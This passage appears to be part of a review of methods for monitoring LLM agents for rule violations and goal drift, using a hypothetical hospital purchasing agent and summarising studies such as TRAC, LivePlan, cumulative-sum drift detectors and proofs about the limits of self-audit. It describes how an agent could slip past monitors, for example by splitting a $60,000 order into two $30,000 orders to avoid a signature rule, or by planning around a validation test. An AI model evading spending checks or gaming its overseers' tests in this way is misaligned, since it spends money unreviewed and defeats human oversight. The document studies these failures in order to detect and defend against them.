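Labelling errors can also outlast the event that caused them. If the labeller mistakes the email about Priya for a signature, the formula for that order becomes "true" and the monitor stops checking it. If the labeller misses a real signature, the monitor blocks a legitimate order. TRAC has a variant that resets each rule after a verdict, so that a single error does not have a permanent effect. However, the variant resets after "satisfied" as well as after "violated". Order A's signature at event 2 would therefore satisfy the signature rule and restart it, and the proper commitment at event 3 would count as a violation. The hospital would do better to reset only after violations, and to take signatures from the finance office's file wherever it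 can.

An alternative is to give a language model the whole log and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with theirs on logs they generated by having several models play the three games under written rules. The truck puzzle had 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. Some judge models received only the rules and the log. Others also received examples of compliance and violation, and a third group received the correct true-or-false statements for every step as well. The researchers scored each method over 40 runs with F1, which falls when an auditor misses violations or reports false ones.

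TRAC with a language model as its labeller scored highest throughout, and TRAC with a small labeller beat the largest models working as judges. Giving the judges correct statements did not reliably help them, which suggests that they struggled more with tracking sequences over time than with recognising single facts. However, the researchers determined the correct answers by running TRAC with perfect labels, so TRAC with a perfect labeller would have earned full marks, while a judge that interpreted a rule sensibly but differently from TRAC would have lost points.

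A second experiment tested the judges without this complication. The researchers wrote artificial logs with lines such as "a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer" and asked whether one event was eventually followed by another. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, then fell to nearly random guessing. The strongest models did well with gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but they too lost accuracy when the pattern had 16 alternative paths. More rules and more details per step also lowered accuracy. The models named in the paper date from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools for the task. Newer ones may follow longer sequences, and a model that can run code could write its own small monitor.

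TRAC can also act before a violation. In a version that predicts, it samples several possible continuations from the agent, counts how many would break a rule within the next few steps, and intervenes if the share is too high. If 3 of 10 continuations led to an unsigned order and the threshold were 25%, the monitor would step in. The researchers looked three steps ahead and tried three responses:

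- choosing the best of five alternative outputs
- adding a reminder of the rule at risk to the agent's instructions
- taking the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction was to obey the rules

For every combination of model and game, at least one of these responses reduced violations, although none was best everywhere. The agents did their tasks about as well as before. Without intervention, they broke the rules even though they had seen them at every step. The predictions assume that no new information arrives during the next few steps, which is reasonable when the agent is about to commit an order but much less so when it is waiting for a supplier's reply.

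### Fixed signals and a separate adviser

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, built a monitor whose rules concern how an agent works. Their system, LivePlan, watches SWE-agent, an open-source agent that fixes reported problems in software. As the agent works, ordinary code graphs its thoughts and actions and records which phase of the job each step belongs to, without needing a language model to judge anything.

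The code looks for ten warning signs. Five of them block the agent's next action:

- editing code before finding the fault
- finishing without a fix
- submitting a fix without testing it
- going round in circles in its reasoning
- going round in circles in its actions

The other five let the action go ahead but add advice. Four apply when the agent spends more than seven consecutive steps in one phase (searching, reproducing the fault, editing or testing), and the fifth applies when it repeats an earlier action. The researchers took the seven-step limit from earlier runs, in which the longest phase averaged 5.64 steps when the agent succeeded and 7.61 when it failed.

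When the monitor finds a warning sign, it either sends a fixed message or asks a stronger language model what the agent should do next. The researchers tested this on the Python problems in SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software issues, with three models in the role of the agent. The percentages of problems solved were:

| Arrangement | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
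| SWE-agent alone | 21.8 | 13.2 | 52.5 |
| Second attempt with a new plan from the adviser | 18.8 | 18.2 | 50.4 |
| Monitor with fixed messages only | 25.0 | 18.9 | 54.2 |
| Adviser every five steps, no monitor | 28.8 | 26.1 | 54.5 |
| LivePlan | 34.1 | 28.4 | 58.0 |

Most of the improvement depended on the stronger model's advice, since the monitor gained only two to six percentage points with fixed messages. The monitor improved the timing of the advice. An adviser that spoke every five steps made the agent fail on 16, 11 and 17 problems that it had solved alone, compared with 2, 2 and 7 for LivePlan. An adviser told to find faults may find them even in a run that is going well. The monitor took a few milliseconds per problem.

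Agents like these can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on problems where SWE-agent alone had given the same result twice. LivePlan still came first, but its advantage over SWE-agent alone shrank from 12.3 to 7.2 points, from 15.2 to 9.9 and from 5.5 to 3.4, and the smaller figures are the safer estimates.

"Drift" in this study means departing from good working habits, which is different from goal drift. An agent could go through the steps of finding, fixing and testing on the wrong task without triggering a warning. LivePlan also lets the next action through after blocking five in a row, so that the agent does not get stuck. This makes sense for a tool that helps programmers finish their work, but a hospital could not use a spending limit that an agent can exceed on the sixth try.

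### When no exact rule is available

The hospital might also let its agent write to suppliers and want to stop misleading messages. No short formula defines "misleading", so the monitor would have to rely on a learned judgement of how misleading each message is. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes an architecture for such cases. A Proposer (the agent) suggests an action, a Safety Oracle scores it, and an Enforcement layer applies the organisation's policy to the score. The Oracle never decides what happens, and the organisation can correct it without retraining the agent.

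Along with the safety score, Enforcement receives a measure of how unsure the Oracle is of that score and a measure of how little anyone has checked cases of this type. If either measure exceeds its threshold, Enforcement refuses the action and sends the case for review, even when the score looks safe. Such a case differs from one that TRAC labels "undecided", which future events could still settle. Waiting will not make a doubtful message to a supplier any clearer, so somebody has to look at it.

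Malomgré and Simoens tried the design on 15 fixed cases of a simulated assistant that answers patients' messages. At first, Enforcement allowed 6 replies, blocked none and sent 9 for review. After two rounds of corrections to the Oracle and its record of checked cases, it allowed 9, blocked 6 and sent none for review. In another demonstration, they started with a learned scoring function that wrongly rewarded 4,927 of the 8,000 points on a grid. Twelve rounds of small corrections removed every error and left all 783 correct rewards in place.

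Both demonstrations tested the corrected system only on the cases or points that had prompted the corrections, so they offer no evidence about new ones. A hospital would want to know how often the Oracle is confidently wrong about new messages. The researchers present the demonstrations as proof that the parts work together, and don't claim that the system is ready for clinical use or safe in production.

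### Two orders of $30,000

Suppose every label is correct and the monitor never misses an event. The storeroom needs $60,000 worth of gloves, and the agent buys them in two $30,000 orders, on Monday and Tuesday. Neither order is over $50,000, so c is never true and the monitor reports no violation, even though the hospital has spent $60,000 without anyone in the finance office looking at it.

The agent may not have meant to avoid the signature. Perhaps the supplier delivers at most 300 boxes at a time, or perhaps smaller orders went through faster in the past and the agent kept placing them. Unlike in symbolic drift, "an order over $50,000" still refers to what it always did. But the head of procurement was using it to stand for any large spending decision, and some of those decisions no longer involve an order over $50,000.

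The hospital could add up the agent's commitments to each supplier over any seven days and require a signature once the total passes $50,000. This is still a safety property, and it would catch the order on Tuesday. But the agent could evade it by buying half the gloves from another approved supplier or waiting eight days between orders. A ward that needs $11,000 of saline every weekday would also reach $55,000 each Friday and need a signature for routine stock. Tighter rules catch more evasions but also obstruct more ordinary work, and nobody can list every evasion in advance.

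Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a vaguely worded requirement may be hard to capture in a formula, and that formal rules can miss much of what a social concept involves. They also warn that too much confidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems. A hospital could easily feel reassured if the monitor kept finding no violations of the signature rule, even though its agent had been splitting orders for months.

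### Specifying the goal more than once

One reply is to describe the goal in several overlapping ways and stop the agent when the descriptions conflict. The forum post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* develops this idea. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it.

The post borrows its method from machine learning, where developers test a trained model on data they kept out of training. A model that has merely memorised its training data will do badly on this test. A principal could do something similar with a goal by describing the desired outcome, the sort of plan that should lead to it, and the effects it should have later. Some of these descriptions form a target goal, which the agent tries to achieve, and the rest form a validation goal, which it does not optimise for. If a plan meets the target but fails validation,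 the target probably has a loophole.

In the post's example, the target is hot coffee on the user's desk within five minutes. The validation goal includes making no loud noises, using the kettle in the kitchen, and leaving the number of people in the house unchanged. For the hospital, the target could be the existing mandate, and a held-back check could be the share of spending that the finance office signs for. Suppose the office normally signs for $300,000 out of $500,000 a month, or 60%. An agent that split every large order would reduce that share to zero, and the check would catch this even if nobody had anticipated split orders. Splitting a single $60,000 order would lower the share only to 48%, which might also happen in an ordinary month.

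The post concedes that an agent that knows its plans will face a validation test can treat the test as an obstacle and plan around it. The post therefore proposes giving the agent the goal of pursuing the target if the target is correctly specified, and shutting down otherwise. To find out which applies, the agent would work out what plan it would make if it cared only about the target and did not know about the test, then check that plan against the validation goal. The designer would also make the agent value shutting down more than continuing, so that if it rigged the test, it would do so in favour of its own shutdown.

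Commenters doubted that this would work. One argued that an agent useful enough to prefer some plans to others would also have reasons to influence which plans passed. The post's author replied that the agent would want an honest result because it needs the information, much as a patient has no reason to falsify a medical test. But a patient already wants to be healthy, and the commenter pointed out that nobody can assume an agent wants what people really want. The post reports no experiments to settle the dispute. An external validator can avoid part of this problem by holding the validation goal and running the test itself, as long as the agent cannot learn what the test contains.

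Redundancy has drawbacks even when the agent never tries to get round it. Someone has to write the extra descriptions and keep them current. If the hospital keeps adjusting the target until plans pass, it has in effect trained on its validation data, and passing is then only weak evidence that a plan is good. Unusual but good plans will also fail. If a supplier offered half price on three months' worth of gloves, a check for normal order sizes would stop a purchase that the head of procurement might have welcomed. The post's answer is that validation should include only things that people actually want, not their guesses about what a solution will look like. This is sound advice, but a hospital that wants normal order sizes to save storage space may overlook that it also wants discounts.

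False alarms also add up. Suppose the hospital holds back ten checks, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing each day for innocent reasons. The daily chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, so the agent would stop roughly three times a month when nothing was wrong. One commenter supported the design provided the institution responded to every shutdown, for example by rethinking the target. With three false alarms a month, the institution would soon take shutdowns less seriously. The hospital could instead hold the suspicious order while the agent continues buying saline, and stop the agent completely only when several checks fail together.

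## Telling slow drift from ordinary variation

An agent's behavior can drift without breaking any written rule. Suppose the hospital's agent compares quotes from approved suppliers, and supplier 9 wins about 20% of the orders on a normal day. Over a month, the agent compares fewer quotes and reorders from supplier 9 by default. Every order still goes to an approved company, costs less than $50,000 and buys something the wards need. Checking each order separately finds nothing wrong, because only supplier 9's share of the orders has changed.

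A rule on running totals can catch split orders because the limit is a known figure. For the same reason, it can catch the three small payments that together exceed a daily budget in *Five safe actions can create a forbidden world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Supplier 9's share has no such limit, and it varies from day to day even when the agent is working properly.

Any daily limit the hospital set would have to be loose. If the share sometimes reaches 30% on an ordinary day, a sensible limit might be 35%. An agent that settled at 26% would never reach it.

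### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of how far each day's figure exceeds the normal one. Let x(t) be supplier 9's share of the orders on day t, and m its normal average. The test also needs an allowance k, which it subtracts each day so that trivial excesses don't build up, and an alarm level h. The running total S starts at zero, and each day:

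S(t) = the larger of 0 and S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k

The alarm goes off when S exceeds h. With m = 0.20, k = 0.02 and h = 0.20, a rise to a steady 0.26 adds 0.26 − 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.04 a day:

| Day | Share x(t) | Running total S(t) | Cumulative-sum alarm | Daily limit of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.08 | No | No |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.12 | No | No |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.16 | No | No |
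| 5 | 0.26 | 0.20 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.24 | Yes | No |

On day 5 the total equals h but does not exceed it, so the alarm comes on day 6. Without the floor at zero, a few weeks of unusually low shares would build up a negative total that could hide a later rise.

The test also catches a gradual climb. If the share rises by one percentage point a day from 0.20, the test raises an alarm on day 8, when the share is 0.28, while the daily limit would not raise one until day 16. The daily limit is better at catching a single odd day, so a hospital could reasonably run both. A share of 0.40 would exceed the daily limit at once but raise S only to 0.18, after which S would fall by 0.02 on each normal day.

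The last day on which S was zero gives a rough estimate of when the change began, so the hospital knows which orders to review first. This helps because the source of a failure is hard to find afterwards. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which applies cumulative sums to several signals from an agent at once, cites earlier work that identified the faulty step only 14.2% of the time.

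An alarm shows that the share has changed, but not why. Supplier 9 may have cut its prices, so someone has to look at the quotes before calling the change drift.

### Delay and false alarms

A lower alarm level catches drift sooner but raises more false alarms. Suppose the agent places 100 orders a day, each with an independent 20% chance of going to supplier 9. The daily share then has a standard deviation of 0.04. With k at 0.02, a standard approximation gives these averages:

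| Alarm level h | Days to detect a rise to 0.26 | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3.7 | 119 |
| 0.16 | 4.7 | 338 |
| 0.20 | 5.7 | 938 |

Lowering the alarm threshold h from 0.20 to 0.12 allows drift to be detected two days sooner but makes false alarms about eight times as frequent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the agent could do in those two days.

The same settings can produce more false alarms on noisier data. At 25 orders a day, the standard deviation doubles to 0.08, and an h of 0.20 produces a false alarm about every 27 days. Real orders are also not independent, since a week-long discount affects all of them, which makes false alarms even more frequent. The test is also slow to catch changes smaller than k. At 100 orders a day, a lasting rise to 0.21 would take about 140 days to cause an alarm, and then only because of a run of high days.

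*Many Steps into One* (2026) credits Lorden (1971) and Moustakides (1986) with the proof that the cumulative-sum test is optimal, meaning that it has the shortest worst-case delay among tests with equally rare false alarms. This result holds only if the designer knows how the data behave before and after the change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that the usual ways of setting h assume a known or simple pattern before the change, which is impractical for the free-form text that language models read and write. A supplier's share of orders is much easier to monitor than the tone of an agent's emails.

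Detector settings that work for one model may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed detectors on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B in long dialogues, some with drift on a preset schedule. The cumulative-sum detector caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on Llama and 1 of 18 on Gemma. A simpler threshold on a different measure caught 11 on Llama and 16 on Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues without drift. A hospital that replaced the model behind its agent would therefore have to recalibrate its detectors.

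### One real alarm in 22

Even an accurate detector mostly raises false alarms if drift is rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 drifts, the detector catches 95% of those runs, and it wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 runs:

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 100 | 95 |
| Sound | 99,900 | 1,998 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 1 in 22. A clerk who investigates 21 harmless runs for each real problem will probably start to skim. Better detection would barely help, since catching all 100 drifting runs would add only five real alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%.

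A second check can filter out many of the false alarms. If every flagged run goes through another test with the same error rates, and the two tests err independently, about 90 real alarms and 40 false ones remain, so roughly 69% are real. The second test also misses five real cases that the first one caught. The improvement is smaller if both tests make the same mistakes, as they might if both treated a supplier's discount as drift.

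The hospital can also use the detector where drift is more likely. If 1 run in 10 drifts, 84% of the same detector's alarms are real. The experiments on inherited drift suggest that drift is more likely when a new model takes over from an agent that has already drifted.

### Baselines that absorb the drift

The figure for normal behaviour, m, eventually goes out of date as suppliers close, wards open and prices change. But recalculating it every week from the week before can hide the slow drift that the test is meant to detect.

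Suppose supplier 9's share rises by two percentage points a week, to 0.22 in the first week, 0.24 in the second and so on. With m fixed at 0.20, S reaches 0.14 by the end of the second week and passes 0.20 on day 16. If m is instead the previous week's average, each day's share exceeds it by 0.02, the allowance cancels this excess, and S stays at zero. By week 20, supplier 9 receives 60% of the orders and the test has raised no alarm.

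A fixed baseline, however, will eventually flag legitimate changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn or face inputs that adapt to them. The hospital could keep the original m as a permanent reference and change the working one only when the head of procurement approves it. If a supplier closed, for example, procurement could check the quotes, agree that supplier 9 should now receive 25%, and record the change as a decision.

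A baseline can also be wrong from the start. In the dialogues from *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, performance began to decline at the first turn, before any reference period, so the data that defined normal behaviour already contained the decline. The remedy is to take the baseline from work that someone has checked. A hospital might use a month of orders that its staff had reviewed, instead of the agent's first month of orders.

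### How far apart to place outside checks

Statistical tests can detect changes in a pattern. A principal also has to decide how many steps an agent may take before someone checks its work against outside evidence. The rule used earlier to get a gap of 13 steps comes from a short derivation by Li and colleagues.

With p as the reliability of each step (given that the earlier ones were correct) and τ as the target for a segment of L steps, the requirement is p^L ≥ τ. Taking logarithms gives L × ln p ≥ ln τ. Since p is below 1, ln p is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. The longest permissible gap is therefore:

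L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down to a whole number

| Reliability of each step (p) | Gap for τ = 0.5 | Gap for τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.99 | 68 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.999 | 692 steps | 105 steps |

Cutting the error rate from one in 100 steps to one in 1,000 makes the gap between checks about ten times as long. But a 50% chance of an error-free segment is a very lenient target. For a 90% chance, the principal has to check after every second step if the agent is 95% reliable on each step.

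The steps don't have to be independent, because p is already conditional on the earlier steps. But the rule assumes that each segment starts from a correct state and that getting every step right is enough for success. The designer also has to define what counts as one step, and count any step that does irreversible harm as wrong.

If an agent drifts slowly, p may not stay constant throughout the segment. Suppose tests put the agent's reliability at 0.99, but it falls to 0.95 after the thirtieth order. The probability of 68 correct orders in a row is then about 11%, compared with about 50% if reliability had stayed at 0.99. Reliability in short tests is therefore a poor basis for setting long gaps between checks.

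Li and colleagues also calculate what happens across several checks. In a job of 100 steps with p at 0.95, checking at least every 13 steps takes eight checks. If each check repairs an existing error with probability 0.99, the chance that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. With a single check at the end, the limit is 1.0%. These figures can't show which schedule is safer, because both are upper limits and the 3.8% includes errors that a later check repairs. The single check would also have to repair 100 orders as reliably as 13, and the hospital might already have paid for most of them by then.

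### Drift that researchers planted

Methods for detecting drift have had little testing on working agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 262 papers on validating agents. Of these, 105 were mainly about behaviour and only 14 were mainly about whether a system stays valid over time. The survey counted papers but did not assess their quality.

Researchers can test a detector by deliberately adding drift to some runs. They then know which runs should cause an alarm, but they also choose how large and how obvious the drift is.

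*The Sentinel System* gives each proposed action a risk level, then allows, modifies or blocks it. It also keeps a running total of risk, which caught escalation that single-step checks missed. The controlled experiment used both isolated inputs and multi-step scenarios, so the escalation seems to have been part of the test design. Such an experiment can't be used to estimate how well the system would do on a real job. The abstract gives no rates for detection or false alarms. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and an earlier one on the system, from January 2026, contained no experiments.

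Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, designed a monitor for financial institutions that run many agents. It keeps a graph of which agents depend on which, so that a failure in one also blocks every agent downstream. To detect drift, it converts each agent's written reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then compares the average vector from approved runs, g, with the average from the latest 100 runs, p:

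D = 1 − cosine similarity of g and p

D is zero when the two averages point in the same direction. The institution decides how often it will accept a flag on a sound agent, for example in 5% of monitoring periods, and sets the threshold to match. If D is above the threshold but no more than one and a half times as high, a person reviews some of the agent's reasoning. If D is higher, or the review takes too long, the agent goes offline. Most false alarms therefore lead to a review rather than an immediate shutdown.

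In a simulation of 17 agents, the monitor passed all 10 sound agents and flagged all 7 drifted ones for removal. The sound agents scored between about 0.6 and 0.9 times the threshold, and the drifted ones between 3.3 and 8.3 times. The simulation used no language model. Narayanan and Nagaraj generated the vectors artificially and shifted those of the seven drifted agents by a large, fixed amount. The results show that the calculation can separate large shifts from random noise, but the simulation did not test an agent that drifts to 1.1 times the threshold, or one whose reasoning sounds the same while its goal changes.

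The same simulation showed that a common way of setting the threshold makes it too low, a mistake that would also matter with real agents. The method splits the approved runs into halves and measures how much the halves differ. With 500 approved runs, this compares two averages of 250, whose random difference has a variance proportional to 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008. The live monitor compares an average of 500 with an average of 100, for which the figure is 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. As a result, a sound agent in the riskiest group exceeds the threshold about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Narayanan and Nagaraj fixed this by drawing samples of 500 and 100 from the approved runs.

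The corrected threshold still assumes that normal production runs resemble the approved ones. The researchers acknowledge that slow changes in ordinary work could break this assumption. When the underlying model changes, their design suspends the agent and builds a new baseline from fresh validation runs, and people must review at least 10% of those runs. This is safer than letting the baseline follow the agent's recent behaviour.

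### Drift that arose by itself

Drift that nobody planted is more realistic but harder to score, because someone has to establish independently which runs drifted. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, Qwen3-8B, as it revised its own answers to 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. The model received feedback after each attempt and tried again, for up to 20 cycles. They call this recursive self-improvement, although the feedback changed only the prompt, not the model's weights.

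Its "Goal Drift Index" is a weighted sum of four differences between the first answer and the current one. Meaning counts for 0.38, the statistical distribution of the outputs for 0.29, structure for 0.21 and vocabulary for 0.12. The researchers set the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 using a small calibration set with human labels. The index compares each answer with the first one instead of the previous cycle's, so the baseline doesn't move with each small change.

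Quality scores rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The average index was 0.320 in coding, 0.330 in mathematics and 0.354 in truthfulness, all below the threshold. Individual tasks may still have crossed it, since the overall standard deviation was 0.12. All 170 violations of explicit constraints occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications.

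The index measures change, so it also rises when the model corrects a mistake. Replacing a faulty program with a working one changes both meaning and structure, even though it brings the model closer to its goal. The main experiment had no independent record of which tasks had drifted, so we can't tell how many cases of drift the index caught or missed. Sahoo and colleagues also warn that if the original model is misaligned, the index only measures distance from a bad starting point. The paper also gives conflicting figures for a basic result, stating in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did.

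*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to correct drift during search tasks. The paper counts an agent as drifting when a temporary subgoal takes over from the main task. In its example, an agent has already found the actress it needs to answer a question but searches three more times for information about the same film, behaviour the researchers did not plant.

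Their steering agent, also based on Qwen3-8B, first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement about whether stepping in now is likely to change the outcome. If so, it reasons at length and writes an intervention. To train it, the researchers took points from earlier runs, tried several interventions at each one, and compared the results with what happened when the searcher continued alone.

On seven question-answering benchmarks, the trained steering model raised the searcher's average F1 score (how closely its answers match the correct ones, out of 100) from 42.70 to 49.36, with about one intervention per task. Without training, the same model added only 1.84 points. Some of the gain might come from the steering model being stronger than the searcher, Qwen2.5-7B. But stepping in during the task seems to have helped in its own right, because training the stronger model to plan the task in advance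 or check the answer at the end added only about 3.2 and 2.2 points, respectively. The trained steering model also improved three searchers it had never worked with, by 5.92 to 15.78 points.

The researchers scored the final answers, not whether each intervention had corrected a real case of drift. The results show that well-timed advice improves search, but they don't include rates of missed drift or false alarms. They also provide little evidence about an agent that pursues the wrong goal efficiently, because training rewarded correct answers to questions with clear goals.

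Poor supervision made results worse in a version with five cooperating agents. When the untrained model intervened at every handover, the average score fell by 7.14 points and the number of turns per task rose from 9.2 to 24.1. The trained model, with the same chances to intervene, raised the score by 5.34 points and used 11.9 turns.

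## What a system can and cannot learn by auditing itself

External detectors and steering models cost money, and someone has to connect them to the agent's work, so it would be simpler if the agent checked itself. In a self-audit, an agent judges its own conduct from its internal record, meaning everything it can read. People already rely on self-audits. Arjmandi points out that most evaluations of agents score a task as done when the agent reports that it is done.

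Critics of self-audit make four main arguments: the record may not contain the answer, no algorithm can predict every agent's future, Gödel's theorems limit what a system can prove about itself, and nobody should judge their own case. The arguments vary in strength, and the first three also apply to many external validators.

### Two runs with the same record

Li and colleagues prove their result about records from three premises:

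1. Two possible runs leave exactly the same internal record, but only one of them has drifted.
2. The monitor reads nothing except that record.
3. To certify drift correctly, the monitor must answer "no drift" for every run without drift and for no other run.

The monitor receives the same input from both runs, so it gives the same answer for both. But the third premise requires different answers, so the monitor is wrong about one of the runs. A committee of ten monitors reading the same record would do no better, because each member would also give the same answer for both runs. The proof makes no assumptions about how the monitor works or how capable it is.

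The takeover of supplier 12 could produce such a pair if the standard is "companies whose factories we have inspected". In one run, the new owner keeps production in the inspected factory, and in the other, it moves production elsewhere. The register, invoices, emails and delivery times are the same in both runs. If the agent reports no drift, it is wrong about the second run, and if it reports drift, it is wrong about the first.

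The first premise does not always hold, so someone has to establish it for each deployment. In the spending limit example, the agent can read both the order total and the finance office's signature file. If the file is genuine, two runs with the same record cannot differ on whether a large order lacked a signature, so a self-audit could determine whether one did.

Li and colleagues also show that extra information solves the problem exactly when all runs that share both the record and the new information have the same verdict. Company filings would meet this condition if owners always reported a move before it happened. If owners can report it three months late, the two runs at the hospital may remain indistinguishable for that long.

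The proof rules out perfect certification, but a hospital might settle for a good guess. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states the limit on guessing for any monitor that reads a single run. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad runs the monitor catches and the share of sound runs it passes:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the records of sound runs differ in frequency from those of bad runs. It is 0 if both kinds produce the same records equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record. Suppose 10% of deliveries from the inspected factory arrive late, compared with 30% from the new one, and a single delivery offers no other clue. TV is then 0.2, and no monitor can exceed 60%. Flagging every late delivery reaches this limit, since it catches 30% of the bad cases and passes 90% of the good ones, an average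 of 60%. A record of many deliveries would allow a better guess.

### An agent that waits for a program to finish

A self-audit could also look ahead and ask whether the agent will ever drift. No algorithm can answer this for every agent, for the same reason that no release test can. Applied to purchasing, Li and colleagues' construction works like this:

1. Take any program and any input to it.
2. Build a purchasing agent that starts out buying only from approved suppliers and carries out one instruction of the program before each order.
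3. If the program finishes, the agent buys from anyone from then on. Until then, it keeps to approved suppliers.
4. The agent therefore keeps its goal forever exactly when the program never finishes.

An algorithm that could always predict whether an agent will keep its goal could also solve Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever finish. No algorithm can do this, because a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

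As with release tests, the limit does not apply to narrower questions. Anyone can check a fixed number of steps in a known environment by simulating them. The hospital can't simulate next month's supplier emails because it lacks information, not because the question is undecidable.

Li and colleagues note that the limit also applies to external validators, because several verifiers working together amount to a single algorithm. They conclude that someone has to check the agent while it runs, but the theorem does not rule out the agent doing some of that checking itself.

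### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorems concern formal systems, which derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The first theorem shows that any consistent system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose rules a machine could list, cannot prove some true statements. The second shows that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

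An argument from Gödel's theorems against self-audit must assume that an AI is a formal system of the kind the theorems cover and that freedom from drift is a form of consistency. Both assumptions are doubtful. A language model runs on fixed rules, but the sentences it produces aren't theorems. It can contradict itself, and it can make correct judgements from evidence without proving anything, whereas Gödel's theorems limit only what a system can prove.

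Consistent reasoning doesn't rule out drift. Whether supplier 12 still uses the inspected factory is a fact outside the agent's reasoning, so the agent could buy from the wrong place without contradicting itself. Many useful checks can also be settled by proof. For example, the agent can prove that it placed no order over $50,000 last month by going through a finite list.

The second theorem does offer a useful warning about self-audits. An inconsistent system of this kind can prove every statement, including that it is consistent, so a system's proof of its own consistency would not reassure anyone who doubted the system. Similarly, if an agent's goals may have drifted, its report that they haven't is only as reliable as the agent.

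Li and colleagues use Gödel's incompleteness theorems as an analogy. Turing responded to the theorems in 1939 by adding a system's consistency as a new axiom, which gives a stronger system, and then repeating the step. Adding the axiom is mechanical, but no machine can always recognise which ways of continuing the series are valid. Li and colleagues see a similar need for outside input in AI oversight. However, their results about drift rest on the separate proofs above. A software validator would also face Gödel's limits.

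### Judges in their own case

Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that governance is, by definition, a relation in which one party exercises authority over another, oversees it and holds it accountable. That relation is missing when a party governs itself, so Sawaf concludes that self-governance is not governance, however well it is carried out.

Sawaf argues that refereeing, licensing and auditing each produce a judgement whose authority comes from someone other than the party judged. A football team that officiates its own match isn't refereeing, and a driver who issues herself a licence has no licence. Sawaf rejects self-driving cars as a counterexample because a car's function is to move passengers, which it does whoever steers. Industries that call themselves self-regulating usually give the judging role to someone outside the governed body, according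 to Sawaf.

The example of ultimate frisbee is closer to Sawaf's position than it seems. The sport has no referees, even at its world championships, and the players make the calls. But their opponents can dispute each call, so no team is the sole judge of its own conduct.

A more serious limitation is that the argument concerns whether a system has the authority to clear itself, not whether its self-assessment is accurate. A driver can judge her own eyesight correctly even though she can't license herself. Likewise, the hospital's agent could correctly report that it has stopped consulting the register, and the head of procurement could act on that report.

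Sawaf also applies the argument to developers that supervise their own models, treating this as equivalent to a model supervising itself. But a developer and its model are different parties, and the developer may have a conflict of interest, which calls for different remedies. Sawaf accepts that serious oversight needs access to a model's internals, which only the developer currently has. Sawaf proposes an external judgement layer that connects to the running system and makes decisions others can inspect.

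### New information and a rule for using it

Moving a checker outside the agent achieves little if it reads the same record, which is why a validator that relied on the register missed the takeover of supplier 12. The hospital could instead add the company filings to the agent's internal record. If the filings were prompt and complete, the two runs would no longer look alike, and the proof would no longer apply to the agent's self-audit, even though the checker was still inside the agent.

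Xu tested how much new information helps. In the experiment, an assistant serves several customers from one system, and a user asks for a personal detail such as a delivery address. The assistant leaks data if it gives another customer's address. A single reply can't reveal this if both addresses are equally plausible. One remedy is to run the request again with the other customer's data changed and see whether the answer changes. Another is to compare the reply with the user's stored address. Language models acting as monitors achieved these average scores:

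| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| A comparison rule and a second run it had to imagine | 50.4% |
| The stored value, but no rule | 68.2% |
| A comparison rule and a real second run | 90.0% |
| A comparison rule and the stored value | 100% |

The imagined run matched the real one 1.2% of the time. The study's monitors ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models might make better use of a stored value without a rule, but no model could do better than 50% by imagining the second run, because the single reply contained no evidence of a leak.

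Monitors also failed to use evidence they had. When the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, a 20-line program caught every leak, while nine language models caught 60.9% on average. In a paired test, telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. At the hospital, an agent with the filings might still need an explicit instruction to compare each factory's address with the list of inspected ones.

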